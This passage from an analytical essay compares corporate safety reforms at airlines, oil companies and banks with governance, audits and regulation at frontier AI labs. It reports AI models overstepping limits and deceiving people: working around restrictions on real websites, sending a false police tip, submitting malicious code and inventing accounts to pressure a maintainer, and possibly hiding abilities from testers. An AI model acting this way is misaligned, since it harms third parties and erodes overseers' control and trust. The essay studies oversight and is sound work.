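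The Trust could matter more after the founders leave, because they could no longer outvote it as a bloc when it chooses the board. Few companies have planned so explicitly for their founders' departure. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust would defend safety in particular, because its members seem to him suited to sound governance rather than AI safety.

Commercial pressure comes from Anthropic's financial commitments as well as its shareholders. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion of cash. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that they could support a pause. During a pause, it could still earn money from existing models, but customers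 might leave for better ones while it still had to pay its bills.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even though it warns that such AI could escape human control. They also say that the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

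Anthropic's share filing supports the charge that it is racing. Mowshowitz reports that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it tells investors it will otherwise lose to rivals. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation, though it better describes the narrower security standard of May 2025.

The signatories include computer scientists with no obvious stake, such as Judea Pearl and Thomas Dietterich, and potential competitors, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. Another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, is known for wanting AI development to go faster, so the signatories are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do. Anthropic had already answered the main charge in February, arguing that a careful company that drops out of the race leaves it to careless ones. The statement is evidence that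 Anthropic has lost trust among outsiders, but it adds no new information about how Anthropic's staff handle danger.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures are more useful for the reporting test. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and everyday internal work. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

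In one case in July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune reported that Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which probably makes some of them less realistic. OpenAI, by comparison, continued its cybersecurity tests despite early signs of the Hugging Face breach.

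That month Anthropic also published an assessment of a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret, because the institute was publishing its own findings, but it did not play it down.

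Anthropic therefore passes part of the reporting test. It discloses embarrassing facts and acts on them, but it was slow to notice what its models were doing. The disclosures are also about models, so they offer little evidence about whether an employee can safely object to a launch. Anthropic's rules are good on paper, though Boeing also had a confidential channel. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish information periodically about internal reports of non-compliance, but the 2026 policy replaced this with a statement that the company "may" announce the serious ones.

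### Costly decisions and the founders' departure

Anthropic's level 3 safeguards were a burden, but by its own account a reasonable one. Restricting how the US Department of War could use its models hurt it more. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and its contractors. A federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic could not have counted on that ruling or on any goodwill the refusal may have won it. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic, gives it credit for refusing.

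That decision, however, was about how people use AI, not whether to build a more dangerous model. Anthropic withdrew its commitment on building such models before it had to make that choice. According to Mowshowitz, it also told investors that it would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. OpenAI, which has a weaker reputation for safety, paused some of its training in 2026, though only after a serious breach. By the standard applied to Boeing and BP, Anthropic has shown that it will give up some revenue for its principles, but not that it will give up its competitive position. Mowshowitz has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

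Nobody can apply the persistence test to Anthropic yet, because its founders have not left. The pause commitment lasted two years and five months under the people who made it.

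## What separates the companies that changed from those that relapsed

OpenAI and Anthropic are too young for anyone to know whether their safety practices will outlast their leaders. Most of the seven older companies have longer records. Boeing and BP each appear twice in the table below because both tried again after their first reform failed. "Years taken" is the time from the start of a reform until outsiders accepted the result or, at Alcoa, until the injury rate had more than halved.

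| Reform | Trigger | New leader | Outside pressure | Who checked progress | Years taken | Bad news acted on | Costly decisions | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air, 1999 | Fatal crashes | Outsider over flight operations; same owners | Government flight cuts, then suspended partnerships; over 3 years | Delta | About 3 | Little evidence | Passed, with commercial reasons | Passed |
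| Boeing, 2019 | Two crashes | Board member | FAA took over some certificates; ongoing | FAA, in part | Blowout after 4 | Failed | Little evidence | Not reached |
| Boeing, 2024 | Door-plug blowout | Outsider | Production cap; nearly 3 years so far | FAA | 2 so far | Unclear | Improved, under pressure | Too early |
| BP, 2007 | Texas City explosion | Insider | Fines and inspections; about 5 years | Expert, for US refineries only | Blowout after 3 | Failed | Mixed | Not reached |
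| BP, 2010 | Deepwater Horizon | Insider | Prosecution, contract ban, monitors; up to 9 years | Monitors and auditors | Up to 9 | Little evidence | Improved, under pressure | Partly |
| Alcoa, 1987 | None | Outsider | Little | Alcoa itself | About 5 | Mostly | Passed | Passed, for everyday injuries |
| DuPont, 2010 | Fatal accidents | None brought in for safety | Investigators' recommendations; several years | Chemical Safety Board, for specific fixes | Fatal accident after 4 | Failed | Failed | Not reached |
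| Wells Fargo, 2016 | Unauthorised accounts | Insider, then outsider | Federal Reserve order; 8 years | Federal Reserve and outside reviewers | Nearly 10 | Probably improved | Some evidence | Too early |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2018 | Series of scandals | Insider | Extra capital; 4 years | APRA and Promontory | 4 | Probably improved | Little evidence | Half passed |

None of these reforms clearly passes all three tests. The evidence is thinnest on reporting, because warnings that managers heed rarely become public.

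Evidence on costly decisions is also weak, because most companies made them while an outsider could reward them for it. Commonwealth Bank made one after its penalty ended. Its *CBA update on ASIC Better Banking and Beyond Project* (2025) promised another A$68 million to concession customers who had paid unusually high fees, bringing the total to about A$93 million. But a report by the securities regulator had prompted the payments, and they came to less than 1% of the bank's annual profit.

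Whether the new leader came from outside made little difference. O'Neill at Alcoa and Greenberg at Korean Air were outsiders, but Dudley at BP and Comyn at Commonwealth Bank had risen through the companies they reformed.

The quality of outside checks mattered more. When reforms failed, outsiders had usually checked only part of the company or whether it had fixed one fault. BP's expert monitored its refineries while the danger grew in its drilling operations. The Chemical Safety Board praised DuPont's new welding rules a year before an unrelated accident at the company killed four people.

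Most of the companies that reformed more successfully faced broader checks by someone who controlled something they wanted. Delta reviewed Korean Air before agreeing to resume their partnership and concluded that the airline met international safety standards, UPI (2001) reported. Delta was not neutral, because it had helped design Korean Air's training and stood to earn money from the partnership. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco ran its own checks at Wells Fargo in addition to the outside review, according to the Federal Reserve.

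### A leader, an accident or continuing pressure

Alcoa is the only company in the table where a new leader seems to have produced lasting change almost alone. It was already fairly safe, and injuries were frequent enough that managers could see every week whether safety was improving. BP after 2007 least supports the idea that a new leader is enough. Hayward had a clear mandate to improve safety, yet the Macondo well blew out within three years of his appointment.

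No company in the table made a lasting change because of an accident alone. DuPont is the clearest example, since it had fatal accidents at two plants in 2010 and still left known hazards in place at a third. After an accident, a company knows which part failed, and managers can replace it without asking why they had ignored the warnings about it.

In the successes other than Alcoa, a public failure discredited the old way of working, an executive had the authority to change it, and outsiders then withheld something valuable, such as a partnership or permission to grow, until they had checked the work. Korean Air and Commonwealth Bank fit this description best, and BP's second reform fits it fairly well. Wells Fargo and Boeing's second reform also fit, but nobody knows yet whether their improvements will last.

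Alcoa fits this explanation worst, because it had neither a disaster nor much outside pressure. BP's first reform is also an awkward fit, since it followed a disaster and came with a new chief executive, large fines and an independent expert. It is reasonable to reply that some conditions were still missing, because the expert had no authority over drilling and the fines did not stop BP from doing anything profitable. But it is easy to find a missing condition after a reform has failed.

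How long the pressure lasts may also matter. At the companies Li and colleagues studied, culture changed after a poorly performing chief executive was removed, but the change had reversed by the third year. Delta's suspension of its partnership with Korean Air lasted about that long, partly because the US downgrade of South Korea's safety rating delayed its end, as Ionides reported. The pressure on Commonwealth Bank, Wells Fargo and BP after 2010 lasted longer. By the time it eased, the new practices had survived the period in which the effects of an ordinary change of leader tend to fade.

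Commonwealth Bank then kept paying for checks that no regulator required. Promontory carried out an interim review in 2024 and another in late 2025, and Commonwealth Bank's *CBA Remedial Action Plan sustainability review* (2026) describes both as voluntary. A bank that had lost interest in the reforms would probably have saved the money, although a bank can choose a friendly reviewer.

### Why the large samples find so little

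The cases seem to conflict with the statistical studies, in which new chief executives usually had small or temporary effects. Both can be true if lasting success needs a rare combination of conditions.

Suppose one succession in fifty meets all the conditions and permanently raises a company's culture score by ten points, while the others change nothing. The average rise across all successions would be only 0.2 points. Li and colleagues report that a company's score typically varies by about six points around its own average, so even their large sample of successions might not reveal a rise that small. Large, lasting declines were about as common as improvements, which would make the rise even harder to detect.

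A board that replaces its chief executive and does nothing else should therefore expect little change, even though a few companies have changed a great deal. The studies are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it, because they measured general values rather than safety and did not separate companies under a regulator's order from the rest. Comparing those two groups would test the explanation better than adding more famous cases.

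### The companies missing from the table

People write about companies because they succeeded, like Korean Air and Alcoa, or because they failed badly, like BP and Boeing. If most companies that attempt reform have a new leader and a worried regulator, those conditions will appear in most success stories whether or not they help. The failure rate among companies with the same conditions is more informative.

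Australia's banks allow a rough comparison, because APRA imposed the same kind of penalty, extra capital requirements, on several of them before anyone knew the outcome. Commonwealth Bank took four years to satisfy APRA. Westpac's penalty began in 2019, and APRA removed half of it in July 2024 and the rest in 2025.

ANZ, another large bank, had to hold an extra A$500 million in capital from 2019. It ran a repair programme, but APRA saw no substantial improvement and raised the requirement to A$750 million (Libatique, *APRA hikes ANZ's capital buffer to $750 million*). Years of pressure from a capable regulator had still not been enough by April 2025, when APRA (2025) raised the requirement again, to A$1 billion.

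One difference is that Commonwealth Bank and Westpac both had court-enforceable undertakings and independent reviewers, whereas ANZ gave its undertaking only in 2025. An agreed plan and regular checks may therefore have mattered more than the cost of the extra capital. Three banks are too few to prove this, and ANZ may simply have had harder problems.

Smaller failures attract even less attention, and few people outside Australia will cite the case of Bendigo and Adelaide Bank. In August 2026, APRA placed conditions on the bank's licence after its earlier efforts had not produced sustainable improvement (APRA, 2026).

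Completed conditional restrictions are also a biased sample. A regulator lifts a restriction when it believes the company has improved, so every company that completes one looks like a success. A list of finished cases leaves out the failures, which are still under restriction, as ANZ was in 2025.

Some companies do not survive long enough to reform. Pan Am and Spanair were already in financial trouble when they suffered major disasters, and both closed within a few years, as the aviation safety researcher Arnold Barnett recounts in INFORMS's *The loss of Malaysia Flight 370* (2015). Li and colleagues checked whether such disappearances distorted their results by repeating the calculation for companies that had left the stock market, and found that culture was about as persistent in those companies. Nobody has made a similar check for safety reforms.

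The table also leaves out successes that drew little attention. Barnett notes that US Air had five fatal crashes between 1989 and 1994 and none in the following two decades, yet it is rarely cited as a model of reform. Companies that correct their habits before anyone dies are even harder to identify. The table could therefore make success look either more or less common than it is.

Even with a complete list, the causes would be hard to separate. After a disaster, a company often gets a new leader, a larger safety budget and closer inspection within months of each other. The order of events occasionally rules out a cause. Korean Air tightened its promotion rules before Greenberg arrived, so he cannot have caused that change. But no company in the table got only one of these changes while an otherwise similar company got none.

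### How long a clean record has to be

A company may also look reformed because it has been lucky. Suppose that it has had a major accident every five years on average, and that a reform halves the risk, to one every ten years. If accidents strike independently, the chance of having none in *n* years is *e*^(−*n*/5) at the old rate and *e*^(−*n*/10) at the new one:

| Years observed | Chance of no accident if nothing changed | Chance of no accident if the risk halved |
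|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 61% |
| 10 | 14% | 37% |
| 15 | 5% | 22% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 5% |

Five years without an accident is weak evidence that a company has changed, since a company that changed nothing has more than a one in three chance of the same record. That chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold in statistics, after 15 years. Even then, the company has shown only that its risk is probably lower than before. To show with the same confidence that the risk has at least halved, it needs 30 years without an accident.

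Most companies that had halved their risk would fail even the 15-year test, because they would have only a 22% chance of avoiding an accident for that long. A fairer test would count accidents and allow for some. Over a century, such a company could expect 20 accidents at the old rate and 10 at the new one. Twelve or fewer would be convincing evidence of improvement, and a company with half the risk would have about a 79% chance of achieving that, but no board or regulator can wait a century for the result.

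In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock describe the same problem with self-driving cars. The safer the cars are, the longer it takes to measure their fatality rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that this rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

BP's falling count of leaks is better evidence that it changed than its record of more than 16 years without another disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon. If BP's underlying rate were one such disaster every ten years, it would have about a 19% chance of going that long without one. At one every five years, the chance would be about 4%, but that rate is based on two disasters that happened to fall close together. BP has also sold many of its installations, which by itself makes a disaster less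 likely. When a company has 100 leaks a year, a halving should be visible within a few months, provided that employees still report them.

Korean Air's recent record is more persuasive because its earlier record was bad. An airline that loses six aircraft in a decade needs only about five years without a loss to reach the 5% threshold. Some of the improvement was industry-wide. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* describes research by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, which found that the risk of death per passenger boarding has halved roughly every decade since the late 1960s.

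Bad safety records also tend to improve because they were partly due to bad luck. Among 56 large airlines, the ten with the highest rates of fatal accidents from 1985 to 1999 all had lower rates over the next 15 years, and they cannot all have had a reformer like Greenberg. Luck can also make a good record worse. Malaysia's airlines had no passenger deaths from 2000 to 2007, then lost two airliners in 2014, one of which was shot down. Barnett found that over the full 15 years, the country's record was not statistically different from that of similar countries.

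## Which methods of reform could work at frontier AI companies

The older companies' experience may not carry over to AI. Frontier AI companies are younger, their staff can leave more easily, and the worst harm they could do might come without a smaller disaster first. Most of the methods that worked elsewhere exist in AI only in weak or voluntary forms. New laws in California and the European Union have begun to change that, but no regulator has yet made a frontier AI company prove that its safety culture has improved.

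### How AI companies differ from the older ones

An AI company has had less time to form habits than Boeing or BP, and one that hires quickly can change the makeup of its staff without dismissing anyone. If a company doubles in size every year and nobody leaves, three quarters of its employees will have worked there for less than two years. But existing managers choose the newcomers, and in Van den Steen's model, managers hire people who share their beliefs. Fast hiring also brings in people who don't know why a precaution exists, as it did in Boeing's factories after the pandemic.

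Founders hold unusual power at most of these companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a majority of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. Founders with this much control can delay a product without asking shareholders, or release it despite calls for a delay.

AI researchers have far more bargaining power than refinery workers, because they can join a rival within weeks. That power may not last. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. A company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to fear their resignations, and it will have fewer people who could notice that something is wrong.

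Competition mostly makes reform harder. Airlines that don't want to wait for a Boeing plane may wait years for an Airbus, but many of an AI company's customers can switch to a rival's model almost immediately. Competition rewards safety only where customers can see it, for instance when a business refuses to buy a model that leaks the business's data.

If a company uses a dangerous model only internally, outsiders may not know it exists. But software can record everything the model does, so the company could give reformers a more complete count of near misses than they could get at Boeing, where nobody wrote down that workers had opened the door plug.

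The hardest difference to deal with between AI and older industries is that AI companies may not be able to rely on learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that older industries improved their safety gradually after things went wrong, whereas some AI harms could be global or irreversible. AI models, unlike industrial equipment, might also hide dangerous abilities from the people testing them. Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate how new the problem is, because most disasters come from known hazards that an organisation failed to act on. The Hugging Face breach supports both views. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of it for two months, and although this failure was mild enough to serve as a warning, the next one may not be.

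Reform may also take too long. In the older cases, lasting change took between three and ten years. If a reform started now and took as long as Commonwealth Bank's, it would finish in late 2030, well after the date by which OpenAI expects AI to be doing much of its research.

### Replacing leaders

Replacing the chief executive is unlikely to change a company's culture much. In large samples, new chief executives usually had only a modest effect on culture, and at most frontier AI companies nobody can remove the founders. OpenAI's board has the legal power to dismiss Altman, but when the previous board did so in 2023, he returned within days.

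Korean Air's example suggests a more realistic version, in which the owners stay but give an outsider authority over safety. An AI company could give a new head of safety control over testing and release. This would work only if the founders agreed to it and then tolerated the delays, so it depends on their convictions or on someone outside the company making it worse for them to refuse.

### Pressure from staff and work from inside

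Google is the longest test of staff pressure in AI. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protesters had won a costly concession, but Google dropped the promise in February 2025, less than seven years later. About 200 Google DeepMind employees who objected to military contracts in 2024 got no comparable concession.

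Staff at one company also risk letting a rival overtake their employer if they slow it down. They can avoid this by organising across companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a letter that 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other labs signed in July 2026, one of several calls that preceded OpenAI's proposal for shared limits. The letter may have influenced that proposal, but nobody has shown that it did.

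Employees can do much useful work from inside that is less visible than a petition, such as building a monitor, rewriting a release checklist or insisting on another test. The change efforts in Smith's survey did better when they had mid-level sponsors. But employees who stay may change more than the company does, because they tend to absorb their colleagues' beliefs, and researchers who own valuable shares have a reason to find a launch acceptable.

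### Safety units with independent authority

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) examined how safety warnings were passed up inside OpenAI at the time. The Preparedness team reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass its warnings to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members, who rotated yearly and had no protection against removal. The board was therefore supposed to check the chief executive using information from people he had chosen. Wells Fargo's board similarly depended on the head of the retail bank for information about dismissals.

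Caputo proposes borrowing from agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and which doesn't rely on Congress for its budget. An AI company's board would approve appointments to the safety unit, the chief executive could not easily dismiss its members, and its funding would not depend on the company's growth. Paying members in cash instead of shares would help too, because they would not lose money if a delay lowered the share price.

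BP's central safety function, which had the authority to stop work, is the closest precedent for frontier AI companies. The clearest example of what to avoid is NASA's safety office, which lacked independence. OpenAI's board safety committee can now halt a release, which is more authority than Caputo described in 2024. However, the committee has no known staff of its own.

Google DeepMind also answers to its parent company. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. A safety unit inside DeepMind could therefore convince DeepMind's chief executive and still be overruled by Google.

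Independence slows decisions and may lead engineers to treat safety as another department's job. Caputo accepts the slower decisions but thinks companies would also need outside regulation.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Whistleblowing, incident reporting and penalties all depend partly on the law. The main rules for frontier models are these:

| | California | New York | European Union | United Kingdom |
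|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act | No dedicated law |
| In force | January 2026 | Due January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | – |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Companies that sign the code of practice give theirs to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay | Voluntary |
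| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | The higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide revenue | – |
| Power to stop a model | No | No | Can restrict or withdraw it within the EU | No |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares, about 81,000 times California's maximum fine. A European fine could hurt, since a fine of 3% on $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion.

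California fines companies that break their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives lawyers a reason to write the frameworks vaguely, because a company can't easily break a promise to do what is "appropriate". New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out the ban.

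Britain relies on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute has tested many unreleased models, but only with the companies' consent.

### Protected whistleblowing

One of Boeing's main failures was that employees often never heard what had become of the safety concerns they reported. California's law addresses this by requiring large AI developers to offer an anonymous channel for safety concerns and give each person who reports a problem monthly updates on the company's response. Directors must see the reports at least once a quarter.

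The law protects employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Engineers in other jobs have to rely on general employment law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many dangerous decisions about AI are legal. The law also doesn't clearly protect employees who speak frankly to outside evaluators, which is the issue Korbak's dismissal raised.

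Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the AI Act. British law protects workers who disclose dangers to health and safety, but it was not written with AI in mind. In every jurisdiction, the protection mostly helps after the employer has retaliated. A researcher might win compensation two years later, but her colleagues would have learned much sooner that she lost her job for speaking up.

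### Incident reporting

Aviation has a well-tested way of getting people to admit mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report errors in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty. NASA removes the names and shares what it learns with the whole industry.

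AI has nothing comparable. California law defines four kinds of critical incident, three of which apply only after death, injury or catastrophic harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Most near misses fall outside these definitions, including the false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police.

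Near misses matter most for prevention. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each found that models under test had taken unauthorised actions on real systems. If the first to discover this had promptly told the others, they might have cut off their models' internet access sooner. A confidential reporting system would need an operator that companies trust with their secrets, and companies would have to believe that their rivals were reporting honestly too.

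### Audits that examine culture

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that auditors should examine whole companies, not only their models. Auditors would test software, interview staff and read governance records. They would also see how a company divides its computing power, which could settle disputes such as whether OpenAI's Superalignment team ever got the 20% share it was promised.

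Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what a company tells them. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the organisation as a whole. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

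An audit can go out of date within days because models change so often. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automatic monitoring of the fastest-changing systems, new reviews after serious incidents, and periodic deeper studies of slow-moving matters such as safety culture. To stop companies choosing lenient auditors, they suggest standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they would benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know better than most people what companies refuse to show.

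The best precedents for an outside review of culture are the inquiry into Commonwealth Bank and the expert panel on Boeing, which both drew on documents, interviews and surveys. Audits can still miss hazards, as when one approved inadequate gas detectors at DuPont. OpenAI's pilot with four evaluators is a start, but it focuses on models and the company's tests of them.

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that promises internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary. Its signatories include Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed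 up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". External audits could still make the accord more than self-policing, provided the auditors can publish bad results.

### Lawsuits and liability

Lawsuits can change a product quickly when there is an identifiable victim. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Fixing a feature that is already hurting people is much easier than changing how a company handles a danger nobody has experienced.

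Liability is weakest against the largest risks. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a trillion-dollar disaster hardly more than a $100 billion one. Insurers could help by charging careless companies more, but Brundage and colleagues report that governments have not yet decided whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. Paying compensation does not guarantee reform either. BP paid well over $1 billion to victims of the Texas City explosion and later had the Macondo blowout.

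Lawsuits may do more good by making facts public. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, which the public would not otherwise know.

### Conditional restrictions

Regulators have briefly restricted AI products until the companies made or promised changes. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks, after xAI promised better safeguards.

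In both cases companies responded much faster than the banks did, but they only had to change a product. A restriction aimed at culture would have to last long enough for hiring and promotion to change. Wells Fargo survived more than seven years under its asset cap because banking changes slowly, but a frontier AI company that could not train a larger model for even two years might never catch up. Regulators would hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, and the company's government might think it would help China.

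A milder restriction seems more practical, and Commonwealth Bank did well under the milder of the two banks' penalties. A regulator could limit how many AI agents a company runs internally, or require approval for each new release, and relax the rule in stages as the company met agreed milestones. These might include monitoring all internal agents, resolving staff concerns within a set time and passing an independent survey of employees. The EU could try something similar by restricting a model in its own market, though that wouldn't stop the company from training or using the model elsewhere. No American or British regulator has an equivalent power over frontier models.

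### Limits agreed between competitors

If competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, one remedy is for all leading companies to accept the same limits. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their plan, AI could exceed human ability only up to an agreed limit, which would rise as safety methods improved. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

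Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Those details made conditional restrictions effective at the banks. OpenAI does suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If that rule had applied in September, OpenAI might have had to hold back Astra, which it described as harder to monitor.

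OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Suppose that a passage consists of *N* tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gave the ones that actually appeared the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, with *n* = *N*. Then:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower score.

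In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the measure but identifies two weaknesses. One is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If a second model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, it has predicted the word equally well, but its perplexity is 4. Measuring perplexity per character would solve this particular problem.

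The other weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would barely have reflected the progress between them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on perplexity would be easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. He is probably right, since a company at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't count. That is a reason to add other measures, and neither company has ruled that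 out.

The exchange is encouraging in that two fierce rivals each published data that could help the other, but it has not committed either of them to anything. In June, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Pachocki also endorsed a stronger measure, an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

A private agreement might be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. A safety rationale does not automatically excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Companies face less legal risk when they share safety research or develop technical standards, and the least when a government imposes the limit. As Kaplan describes the proposal,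 each company would adopt the limits individually, which lowers the legal risk but also leaves any company free to abandon them.

Safety rules could also hurt consumers if they reduce competition. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports concern that the largest labs could write rules whose costs smaller rivals can't afford. It also reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would reduce the risk of shutting out small companies, because they don't train those models.

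### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can learn a lot about a company's technology from a few published numbers. Using scores that OpenAI released for 13 models, Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. No company publishes comparable figures on its culture, such as how many launches it has delayed after an employee objected.

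Researchers score companies on what they write and what becomes public about them. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do far better without inventing new practices.

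The gap was widest for governance, where the median company scored 20% and a company combining the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior officer responsible for risk. Three others mentioned a similar role, but Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI did not.

These scores measure what companies promise, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what its framework says. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company's promises and its practice can change independently. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic weakened its promises while its daily practice stayed much the same.

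Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index considered companies' conduct as well as their documents, and criticized Meta's non-disparagement agreement, for example. But they still depend on what reaches the public, so a company with loyal, silent employees may look safer than one whose staff complain openly.

Public evidence about the other large American developers is thinner than for OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of it is unfavourable:

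- Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on it. It did sign the EU's code of practice.
- Meta refused to sign the code. In August 2025 it confirmed that its internal rules had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and it removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta's legal and policy staff had approved the rules, which suggests a problem with judgement as well as enforcement.
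- xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. In 2025 it missed its own deadline for a final safety framework by about three months.

None of this shows how a worried engineer is treated at any of the three companies. Google DeepMind in particular may handle warnings better or worse than its public record suggests. An independent survey with the same questions at every company and results for each team would be more informative than another comparison of frameworks.

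### Reform from inside, compulsion, or neither

One argument for reform from inside is that when no rule covers a safety decision, the people involved are usually the only ones who know it is being made. They can also start immediately, without waiting for a law or a regulator. Alcoa changed this way, and many AI researchers already care about the dangers of their work, unlike Wells Fargo's branch managers. However, insiders usually need their leaders' permission.

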